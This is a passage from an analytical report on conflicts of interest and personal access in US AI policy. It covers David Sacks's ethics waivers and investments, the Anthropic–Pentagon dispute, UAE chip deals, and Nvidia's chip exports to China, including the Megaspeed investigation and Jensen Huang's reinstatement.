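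Sacks made a version of this claim on 1 March 2026, just after Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved to cut Anthropic off from government work. He asked readers to guess where Biden's AI staff went to work after that administration ended, then answered "Anthropic." MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group that supported Sacks, connects the remark to the investor Marc Andreessen's 2024 statement that Biden's officials planned to limit AI to a few large companies. It says Sacks was accusing Anthropic of hiring the people behind that plan. Wilcox (2026) repeated the accusation in a November opinion column for the conservative outlet The Blaze, naming Chhabra and Kelly.

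There is better evidence from before the dispute, when Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the hires had aggravated people working on AI in the Trump administration. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who dealt with Anthropic, also mentioned the company's staff when he defended the supply-chain risk designation. The Daily Wire quotes him as saying that he did not want contractors such as Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model whose bias was "based on their constitution, their culture, their people". The team Chhabra had joined also took part in the negotiations with the Pentagon.

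The timing counts against the claim that hiring Chhabra and Kelly was enough to turn the administration against Anthropic. Both were at the company by mid-2025, and in July of that year the Pentagon awarded it a contract of up to $200 million, although different officials may have made that decision.

Michael also objected to Anthropic's terms, regardless of who worked there. He complained that the terms, which the Biden administration had accepted in 2024, did not let the military use the company's model to plan a strike or move a satellite. Anthropic offered exceptions for certain cases, but he rejected them because he could not predict every future use. His objection explains why the Pentagon would stop buying from Anthropic better than it explains why the Pentagon went on to label the company a security risk. Resentment of Anthropic's staff may have made that later step easier.

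OpenAI, Meta and Amazon also hired former Biden officials, and the administration did not designate any of them a supply-chain risk. Having a Republican on its board did not protect Anthropic either. The company pointed out to The Daily Wire that it had appointed Liddell, but it did so on 13 February, only two weeks before the break. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves* lists other grievances, including earlier clashes over AI policy, chip exports to China and Anthropic's ties to nonprofits that give heavily to liberal causes. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, White House officials blamed the June export order on the way Anthropic had shared its Mythos model.

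Burns's removal suggests that the White House distrusted Anthropic by April 2026, but it is weak evidence on this question because Burns had worked for Anthropic rather than for Biden, and the two sides were already in court by then.

The hires may have hurt Anthropic simply by leaving it short of people the administration trusted. The company spent months looking for someone to run its government relations, and did not come close to hiring a Republican until June 2025. A year later, an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides "just speak in different languages" (*They screwed us*, 2026). If this was the main problem, the remedy was to hire more Republicans sooner rather than avoid Democrats.

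The hires probably irritated officials and made a settlement harder, but the dispute over military use could have ended the contract even without them. Messages that Sacks, Michael and Hegseth wrote before February 2026 would be much better evidence of the hires' effect than their later statements, because officials who already want to punish a company have a strong reason to bring up its Democratic staff.

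### Whether agencies need people from the companies

Defenders of the revolving door argue that the government cannot judge frontier models without people who have built them. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), AI evaluation researcher Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an AI agent that books flights. Older tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, but an evaluator who does not read every step it took can miss a serious mistake. CAISI says in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* that it has recruited leading scientists in machine learning and cybersecurity. Few people have recent experience with the largest models.

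The revolving door may also help the government recruit. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so it cannot match what AI companies pay. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues point out that the prospect of a lucrative job later may attract able people to badly paid government work. The same prospect also gives them a reason not to offend a future employer, and to leave while their contacts are still current.

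Expertise is a much stronger argument for hiring technical staff from industry than for hiring policymakers from it. Burns could have brought knowledge of how developers train and test their models. Sacks and Krishnan, as the Associated Press notes, were experts in technology investment, not in evaluating models. Academics such as Kapoor also have relevant expertise. The main thing outside researchers lack is access, because developers decide who may examine an unreleased model and how closely.

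Recusal is awkward in a field with so few companies. A CAISI director who had just left Anthropic might have to stay out of any test of Anthropic's models for a year, which would keep him from much of the centre's most important work. He could still hire staff and design the methods for every company's tests, while a deputy without ties to Anthropic judged the results of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic would gain little from having a former employee as director if CAISI used the same methods for every company and published the results. But by August 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

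## Officials' financial interests and ethics waivers

People who come to government from the AI industry often hold stakes in AI companies, and shares in private companies can be slow and expensive to sell. American law lets officials keep such investments if they stay out of decisions that affect their holdings, or if a superior gives them an ethics waiver, which is written permission to take part despite the conflict. David Sacks remained a partner in a venture capital firm while he ran the White House's AI policy, and the White House gave him two waivers.

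### What the conflict-of-interest statute forbids

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so an adviser can break this law without signing anything. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison.

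The statute covers the financial interests of the official, a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an organisation the official works for and a prospective employer. Two Office of Government Ethics documents describe the required link between the matter and the money. The summary *18 U.S.C. § 208* says it must be a close causal one, and *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) calls it a "direct and predictable effect". The statute applies to a "particular matter", which can be a licence, a contract or a rule aimed at one industry, but usually not a policy for the whole economy.

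The statute has two large gaps. It does not apply to the president or vice president, and it does not cover the finances of an official's adult children.

Most officials promise to follow the ordinary rule and stay out of any matter that would directly affect their finances unless they first obtain a waiver or qualify for an exemption. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made this promise in an ethics agreement on file with the Office of Government Ethics, and the US Chief Technology Officer made the same promise to the office.

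Under long-standing exemptions for small holdings, an official may work on a rule for an industry while owning up to $25,000 of publicly traded shares in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together. Shares in private companies do not qualify.

An official with a larger interest needs a waiver. The official must first disclose the interest fully. Before the official takes part, the person who appointed the official must then decide in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. Members of advisory committees can get a waiver even if there is a real risk that money will sway them, as long as the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone may request a copy of either kind of waiver, though the agency can withhold some of the information.

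### Special government employees and the 130 days

A special government employee is someone the government appoints to do temporary work for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Congress created the status so that agencies could bring in experts who have other jobs. Section 208 applies to these employees too, but they face looser rules on outside income, and many file confidential financial disclosures.

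Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, cited reports from December 2024 that Trump's team had scaled back Sacks's job because he did not want to leave his firm, Craft Ventures, or become a full-time employee. Her letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, also quotes his plan to spend half his time in Washington guiding policy and half in Silicon Valley. A year has about 260 weekdays, so half of them would use up the 130 days allowed to a special government employee. Any day with more than trivial government work counts towards that limit, so he could keep to it on this schedule only if he did no significant government work from California.

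In September 2025 Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury, with six other members of Congress, asked Sacks how many days he had worked. According to their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), he would have reached his 130th day on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. They asked for a list of the days, the name of whoever was counting them, and whether he had taken meetings or answered emails on government business outside Washington. The White House had said that it counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto czar.

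The letter overstates its case in claiming that Sacks could draw pay from Craft while in government only because of his special status. The ban on outside pay for government work also exempts anyone who serves without a government salary, as Sacks did, although other rules limit what full-time political appointees may earn elsewhere.

Sacks left the post on 26 March 2026, saying he had used up his time. The Revolving Door Project, which is critical of him, counted about 292 business days since he started. He could have stayed within the limit if he worked for the government on fewer than half of them. That seems unlikely given his responsibilities, which included co-writing the administration's AI Action Plan and chairing its working group on crypto, but only his own records could settle the question. Special employees largely count their own days, and the Revolving Door Project notes that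 nobody has the job of removing those who exceed the limit.

### What Sacks sold and what he kept

*U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own. The first waiver, dated 5 March 2025, let him keep hard-to-sell stakes in private crypto companies. These stakes made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets. Weiss lists the largest as BitGo, which stores digital assets for clients, at about 2.5%, and Lightning Labs, at 1.1%.

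The second waiver covered AI. Axios (2025) reported on a White House memo, posted on 13 June, under which Sacks was selling his holdings in foundation model developers and the largest cloud companies, including xAI and Meta. He kept his holdings in many companies that build products with AI.

In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, directly or through Craft. At least 449 had ties to AI. Common Dreams repeated that figure when it reported an advocacy group's call for him to resign. His filings classed 438 of these investments as software or hardware companies, although the companies marketed themselves as AI businesses or sold AI services. Fortune (2025) mentions stakes in the defence companies Anduril and Palantir. The number of investments is a poor guide to their value, since a venture firm may own only a small share of each company.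 Almost every software company now uses AI, so the apparent size of the conflict also depends on which companies are classed as AI companies.

The White House distinguished between companies that make models and companies that use them. That distinction makes sense for a chip licence or a contract with a model developer, but less sense for state AI laws, which Sacks wanted federal policy to override. When he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, he complained that state regulation damaged startups. If he was right, overriding the state laws would make startups more valuable, and he owned stakes in hundreds of them.

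Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that David Sacks's waivers were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), which carries the NPR story, also describes waivers as routine for special employees. Clark objected to how much Sacks's waivers covered. A waiver is somewhat like a pardon, since it gives an official who disclosed everything and stayed within its terms a defence against prosecution.

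### How large a holding must be to matter

White House lawyers argued that Sacks's crypto stakes were too small a part of his assets to influence him. According to the waiver, the remaining stakes made up at most 3.8% of his investment assets. Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, puts his net worth at an estimated $2 billion. If his investment assets come to about the same, the remaining stakes were worth up to $76 million.

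The percentage change in an owner's wealth from a policy is the share of that wealth in the affected holding multiplied by the percentage change in the holding's value. Sacks's crypto stakes are about 3.8% of his wealth, so a law that raised their value by 20% would earn him about $15 million, or 0.76% of his wealth. The same proportional gain for someone with savings of $500,000 would be $3,800. The stakes would have to rise by about 26% to make Sacks 1% richer.

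If the BitGo stake tripled in value, Sacks would gain about $100 million, or 5% of his wealth. Such a rise is unusual for a large listed company but common for a startup.

The White House's reasoning also lets richer officials keep larger stakes. The exemption for small shareholdings uses dollar limits instead, and $76 million is about 1,500 times the $50,000 that an ordinary official may hold across an industry. Judging a stake in proportion to an official's wealth makes some sense, since $15 million probably tempts a billionaire less than it would tempt a civil servant. But venture capitalists also care about their funds' returns because good returns help them raise the next fund. Section 208 partly accounts for this by counting the firm's financial interest as the official's own.

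The AI holdings raise a different problem because they matter most when a policy is broad. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Sacks's 449 AI stakes was worth $400,000. Each would be 0.02% of his wealth, too little to plausibly sway him. Together they would be worth about $180 million, or 9% of his wealth, and a policy that lifted AI companies in general by 10% would bring him $18 million. Section 208 is weakest for such policies, because the broader a policy is, the less likely it is to count as a particular matter with a predictable effect on the official's finances.

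None of this shows that money changed Sacks's advice. He favoured light regulation and had made his career in technology, so he might well have given the same advice without the investments. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of Sacks's AI policy, told NPR that Sacks's judgment bothered him more than his conflicts of interest.

### The case for Sacks

Sacks denied that he benefited from the job. He said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of positions in promising companies "at a substantial cost to my net worth". The claim is plausible because he took no salary, and as a special employee he could not use the tax deferral that full-time officials get when ethics rules make them sell. xAI's valuation also rose steeply in the months after he gave up his stake. The Times concluded that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit", which is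 weaker than saying that he had profited.

Sacks also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. His spokeswoman told the Times that the office had decided he should sell some kinds of AI investment but could keep others. The crypto waiver, as Warren quotes it, supports only the narrower claim that the White House consulted the office but the decision belonged to the White House. An official with no conflict would not need a waiver. Sacks may have been referring to private advice that went further.

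Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, defended Sacks publicly. Benioff wrote that he had never seen Sacks "sharper or more necessary". Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, made the fullest argument. She thought a man with $2 billion was unlikely to have gone to Washington to enrich himself. She accepted that he and his friends would gain if he did the job well, but considered that a minor drawback if the government got competent advice. One billionaire supporter put it to her as "No conflict, no interest." As an example of the alternative, she cited the 84-year-old senator who asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook made money.

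Sacks told Shontell that people learn things in the private sector that academics and think tank staff do not, and that many in Washington had no sense of how damaging their ideas might be to the technology industry. He would still know those things if he sold the shares, so his argument supports hiring investors more than it supports letting them keep their investments. A better argument for waivers is that partners in a venture fund cannot easily sell stakes in hundreds of private companies, and a government that insisted on it would lose most candidates from venture capital. The government could still ask them to give up any profits that accrue while they are in office, for example by donating them to charity, which would remove most of the incentive to favor their investments without forcing a sale.

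Warren and Stansbury proposed a different remedy, the SGE Ethics Enforcement and Reform Act. According to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), the bill would have made Sacks's financial disclosure public and required the Office of Government Ethics to agree before the White House issued his waivers. The second requirement's value as a check depends on the office's independence. Trump had dismissed its Senate-confirmed director, and when Warren wrote in May 2025, the acting director was Jamieson Greer, also Trump's trade representative.

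Sacks kept his influence after leaving the White House post. Trump made him co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Marc Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. He held that role when he reportedly raised the concerns that led Trump to drop the first version of the testing order in May 2026. Because the council is an advisory committee, if Sacks needs another waiver, the White House can use the easier test and decide only whether its need for his services outweighs the potential conflict of interest.

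### Emirati chips and World Liberty Financial

Section 208 applied to Sacks, but it hardly covers the largest conflict of interest that critics allege in Trump's AI policy, which involves the president's family.

Members of the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy, founded the crypto company World Liberty Financial in 2024. Trump reported about $57 million in income from its token sales in his June 2025 financial disclosure. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. He also chairs G42, the country's main AI company, and MGX, a state-backed investment fund. The table puts the two sets of events side by side. It draws on investigations by The New York Times in September 2025 and The Wall Street Journal in January 2026, and on official announcements.

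| Date | World Liberty Financial | Chips for the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | A company that Tahnoon backs agrees to buy 49% for $500 million | – |
| 18 March 2025 | – | Tahnoon meets Trump at the White House |
| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty says MGX will use its stablecoin for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance | – |
| 15 May 2025 | – | Trump announces a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi; the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year |
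| November 2025 | – | Commerce authorises up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips, or their equivalent, for G42 |

The Journal reported that the first payment for the stake sent $187 million to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities linked to the Witkoffs. The stablecoin deal was also valuable because a stablecoin's issuer, which promises to redeem each digital token for a dollar, keeps the interest on the dollars it holds. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as Binance held the tokens.

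Some officials objected to the chip deal because they worried that China could get hold of the chips or use them remotely. G42 had done business with Chinese companies, including Huawei, and had promised to cut those ties when Microsoft invested in it in 2024. Witkoff argued for giving the UAE access, the Times reported. Some officials also thought it improper for Sacks, a working venture capitalist, to help negotiate the deal.

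The administration responded by citing safeguards. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to prevent diversion of the technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres. Sacks argued that smuggling would be easy to detect because server racks weigh about two tons and an inspector could count them. He also argued that Gulf states would buy from Huawei if America refused to sell.

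Counting racks would catch smuggling, but not a Chinese company renting computing time on chips that stay in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department did not issue its rule on renting restricted chips abroad until November 2026, 18 months after Trump announced the deal. But six months after the announcement, it approved far fewer chips for G42 than the UAE had hoped for, with security and reporting conditions, which suggests the objections had some effect.

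The White House denied any conflict of interest and said Trump's assets were in a trust his children managed. Trump said in February 2026 that he had not known about the Emirati stake and that his sons handled the business. World Liberty denied that the investment had anything to do with chips, and the White House said Witkoff took no part in official matters that could affect his finances. The Times found no evidence that either side had offered one deal in exchange for the other.

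The sequence alone is weak evidence of an exchange, because the administration wanted to sell more chips abroad anyway and scrapped Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports that same month. On the day Commerce approved chips for G42, it approved the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and no Saudi stake in World Liberty has become public. The comparison with Saudi Arabia is imperfect, since the Trump family's property business has Saudi partners, but it still counts against the theory that the UAE could get chips only by paying.

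The stake raises a concern even if nobody struck a bargain. A foreign official who decides how his country treats American technology had become a large investor in the president's family business, and the public did not know this when the administration weighed his country's requests. Section 208 does not apply to the president, and it attributes only minor children's interests to an official, while the sons who run World Liberty are adults. It does apply to Witkoff, but chip sales would have no direct and predictable effect on a crypto company unless the two deals were linked, in which case the issue would be bribery. The Constitution bars officeholders from accepting payments from foreign states without the consent of Congress, but the Supreme Court has never decided how that ban applies to a president's businesses.

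### Lutnick's family and Nvidia

Howard Lutnick ran the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald before he became Commerce Secretary in February 2025, and his adult sons now run it. He agreed to give up his stake. While the transfer was pending, the White House gave him a limited waiver to work on general issues that could affect Cantor. The waiver was dated 8 July, nearly five months after he took office, according to ProPublica. A Commerce Department spokesperson told ProPublica that Lutnick had "fully complied" with his ethics agreement and had no gains or losses associated with the transfer.

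Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. Lutnick's Commerce Department decides which Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's chips. Lawmakers had also criticised him for not acting sooner against Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer in Singapore accused of helping restricted chips reach China. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in the Megaspeed case. The Democrats have so far alleged that the holdings influenced Lutnick but have made no finding.

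To test it, investigators would have to establish who owned the shares and when. Financial firms hold shares and options for clients and to offset other trades, so Nvidia stock in a firm's filings doesn't necessarily mean the family gains when the price rises. Section 208 would probably apply to any licence Lutnick worked on if the shares belonged to him, his wife or a minor child, but it would not apply if they belonged to his adult sons, however much the sons gained. In that case, the records of Lutnick's decisions, including any objections from his staff, would matter more than the law.

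## Personal access: Nvidia, the president and chip sales to China

Whatever the inquiry into Howard Lutnick's family finds, Nvidia could bypass him because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, could talk to President Trump. Personal access means being able to reach a decision-maker directly through a relationship, outside the normal procedure, whether or not the decision-maker has a financial interest in the matter. It leaves less of a record than lobbying, since Nvidia's lobbying reports need not mention what Huang and Trump said to each other.

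A company that wants to export a controlled chip normally applies for a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Defense, State and Energy departments can review the application and object. If a chief executive has already persuaded the president to allow the sales, the specialists in those departments still work out the conditions but have little say in whether to sell.

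### The H20 reversal

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to stay within earlier American export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. AMD, its main American rival, expected similar restrictions on its MI308 chip to cost it about $800 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*. Days before the H20 licence requirement, Huang had attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. NPR reported at the time that the administration had shelved the H20 restriction after the dinner, but any such reprieve lasted less than a week.

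Huang then spent months campaigning in person. He met Trump, testified to Congress and formed an alliance with David Sacks, according to *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025). Huang argued that export limits pushed other countries towards Chinese chips. Trump said in July 2025 that he had once thought of breaking up Nvidia, "before I learned the facts here". That month he met Huang in the Oval Office, and within days the government told Nvidia that it would approve licences for the H20.

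Insiders quoted in the American press credited Huang with the change, but officials gave other reasons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, from which the United States wanted rare-earth minerals. He had earlier denied any such link. Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest product, according to Sims in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*.

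The trade explanation has some support. Hawkins (2025) reports in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* that Washington lifted several other export controls in the same weeks, including those on chip design software, which Nvidia does not sell. AMD received the same relief as Nvidia. But Huang's campaign could also have mattered, since the trade talks may have made Trump willing to give up some controls and Huang may have helped to get the H20 included.

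In August Trump told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China and that Huang had talked him down to 15%. No licensing officer could have made that deal. Nvidia gained little from it because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

### The H200 and the security arguments

In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The H200 can do more than six times as many calculations per second as the H20, according to Nvidia's specifications. A month later, the Commerce Department wrote the detailed rule, which replaced a presumption of refusing licences with case-by-case review. Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* describes a ban on military use and a cap on China's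 purchases at half the number of chips sold in the United States. Chinese buyers also had to screen their own customers, and independent US laboratories had to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), a weakly sourced article, claims that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told officials drafting these terms that he had met Trump and Huang, and that "He wants this to go fast." If the quotation is accurate, Nvidia's lawyer was passing on the president's wishes to the officials who were supposed to set conditions on Nvidia. That may have made it hard for them to ask for more time to study the risks.

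The administration argued that the chips it was letting China buy were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes a related argument that the bans had driven Chinese firms to develop their own chips. On this view, selling the H200 would keep Chinese developers on American technology and take customers from Huawei, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. Huang wanted the "American tech stack" to become the global standard, as the dollar is among currencies.

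Opponents replied that an H200 can train modern AI models, regardless of which chips Nvidia sells in the United States. At a House hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and expert witnesses warned that wider access to such chips could greatly strengthen China's AI industry and armed forces. They did not think China was about to overtake the United States, which made some of them more reluctant to help it catch up.

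Much of this disagreement is about how many good chips China could make. If Huawei could supply nearly everything that Chinese developers need, each H200 sold there would mostly replace a Huawei chip, and Nvidia would take revenue from a rival. If Huawei's factories can't keep up with demand, each H200 adds to China's total computing power. The H200 is old by American standards, but the relevant comparison is with what China can produce.

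The claim about dependence is weaker. Chinese regulators considered requiring companies that wanted H200s to buy Chinese chips as well. Such a quota would let China use American chips now and still guarantee Huawei the customers it needs to improve. Stigler's test also applies, since selling only the H20 might have kept Chinese developers on Nvidia's software at less risk. The administration could answer that China had already rejected the H20.

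### What Commerce approved

In December 2025 the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks (2025) announced that Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren had used the 2018 export control law to demand the Commerce Department's information on the planned sales. The public got figures only in November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his own powers under the same law. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000.

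BIS therefore approved about a quarter of what the companies wanted. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review. But RedState, a conservative outlet, notes in *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June, after the period the records cover. Only Tencent was on the list during that period, and its 150,000 chips were 17% of the total. The Pentagon had listed Tencent since January 2025, so Commerce must have known about it.

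Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to the committee. Mast says that two intermediaries named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, are fronts for smugglers, and New York Times reporters found empty offices at their addresses. Nobody has yet shown that Commerce approved sales through either one.

Hardly any of the chips reached their buyers. None had shipped by 11 May, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees export controls, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. Warren was therefore wrong to tell a Senate hearing in December that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. That figure is the number of chips approved for sale, not the number sold, and it includes AMD's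 chips. The records are better evidence of how carefully Commerce judged the risk than of how much computing power China gained.

The reported approvals also show little sign that Commerce favoured Nvidia over AMD. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists approvals of 75,000 chips from each company for Tencent and similar quantities from each for ByteDance. The same figure appears for other large buyers, which suggests that officials may have applied a ceiling.

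### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built data centres across Southeast Asia. It imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment into Malaysia and served Chinese customers, including Alibaba. Renting computing power to Chinese companies was not in itself illegal, but American investigators suspected that some of its restricted chips ended up in China.

The Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce published a joint statement about the case on 17 November 2026. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives a timeline of the case. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. The Justice Department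 later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement omits an episode from August 2025. Teter emailed the Commerce investigators to ask for a meeting and wrote that Kessler had authorised him to contact them, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. The investigators refused. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe* reports that they had not ruled out Nvidia itself as a subject of the inquiry. When they forwarded the email to Kessler, he told them to follow the regulations. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case.

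Nobody has established that Teter's email caused the transfer. Nvidia says it regularly contacts officials to give information and seek guidance, and BIS says it enforced the rules "strictly by the book". If investigators feared that Nvidia could influence their superiors, moving the case to another department may have protected the investigation. Nvidia did not obviously gain from the move, since the Justice Department has sent it subpoenas. A person familiar with the matter told NPR that prosecutors do not regard the company as a target.

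The transfer may still have delayed the quickest remedy, which was for Commerce to put Megaspeed on its Entity List. Listing restricts sales of American technology to a foreign company and doesn't require proof of a crime. Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that "Commerce has the pen", according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Commerce listed Megaspeed on 23 November, 17 months after Nvidia had cut it off. McGuire says that Megaspeed kept buying chips in the meantime.

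House Democrats have asked Lutnick whether Nvidia interfered with the investigation. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* describes their letter and notes that no congressional inquiry has established improper influence.

### Huang's resignation and return

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. On 8 November Jensen Huang admitted to employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife. Nvidia's board accepted his resignation on 11 November, and its chairman said on 17 November that the directors did not intend to bring him back. On 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to the company filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

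Trump and Vice President JD Vance had lobbied the directors that weekend. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said in an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board*. The New Republic's *Trump Sent Vance to Save Jensen Huang’s Butt*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that Vance first consulted Attorney General Todd Blanche and then told directors that the government did not consider Jensen Huang a security risk. Ten days before the vote, Blanche had said that the FBI was still investigating Alice Huang and that his department had not concluded whether she was a spy. Nobody has published the basis for Vance's assurance, though the government could reasonably clear Jensen Huang while still investigating Alice Huang. IBTimes UK's *Trump and JD Vance Lobbied NVIDIA to Reinstate Jensen Huang* reports that Senator John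 Curtis, a Republican, asked who had advised the board and what they had told it.

Trump and Vance had policy reasons for wanting Huang back. Both thought only he could protect American open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, according to the Reuters report in The Standard's *Trump intervened in Nvidia reinstatement*. China leads in such models. Mint's *Inside Trump's Secret Mission to Bring Jensen Huang Back To Nvidia* cites a CNN report that the White House also worried about Nvidia's effect on the stock market and the wider economy. A president with no personal tie to Huang might have shared these concerns but would have been less likely to press a private company's board to rehire him.

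In this case, officials used their access to the company, rather than the company using its access to them. Huang testified that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return. But Huang now knows he owes his job partly to the president, and he may hesitate to oppose him in public the next time they disagree about exports.

### Huang's testimony

Members of two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December and questioned Teter the next day. Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The table separates what people have admitted from what others allege. It draws mainly on KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* and Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

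| Subject | Admitted | Alleged | Denied or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips reaching China | Huang believes that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China | US authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted restricted chips | Megaspeed denies it; Huang denies that Nvidia sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them |
| Alice Huang | Huang had a relationship with her from late 2024 to early 2026 | US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence | China denies it; Huang does not believe it; the Justice Department had reached no conclusion by mid-November |
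| Sensitive information | – | US agencies reportedly suspected that she wanted to learn about Nvidia's chip plans and the administration's thinking | Huang does not believe that he gave her any |
| Huang's earlier statements | In November 2025 he said that Nvidia had found no diversion to China | Warren says that he lied to the public and investors | Huang says that his statements were truthful |
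| Trump's help | Trump called Huang twice after he resigned and pressed the board to reinstate him | Warren suggests that Nvidia's donations bought favours | Huang says that Trump called to ask about his family |

US officials disagree about whether Chinese intelligence recruited Alice Huang, according to the CNN report cited in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Reuters could not reach her for comment. Either answer would leave open whether Megaspeed smuggled chips.

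Huang's admissions raise a policy problem even if every allegation is false. He said he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed in 2024, the year his relationship with its executive began. He did not tell Nvidia's board about the relationship, and he was advising the president on chip exports during the same period. Officials with security clearances must report close ties to foreign nationals, but a business executive who advises the president informally may have no such duty. Meeks said that, according to Teter, Alice Huang had asked for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China while Jensen Huang was travelling there with Trump. If that is true, someone American agencies suspected of spying was trying to get closer to Nvidia's conversations with both governments.

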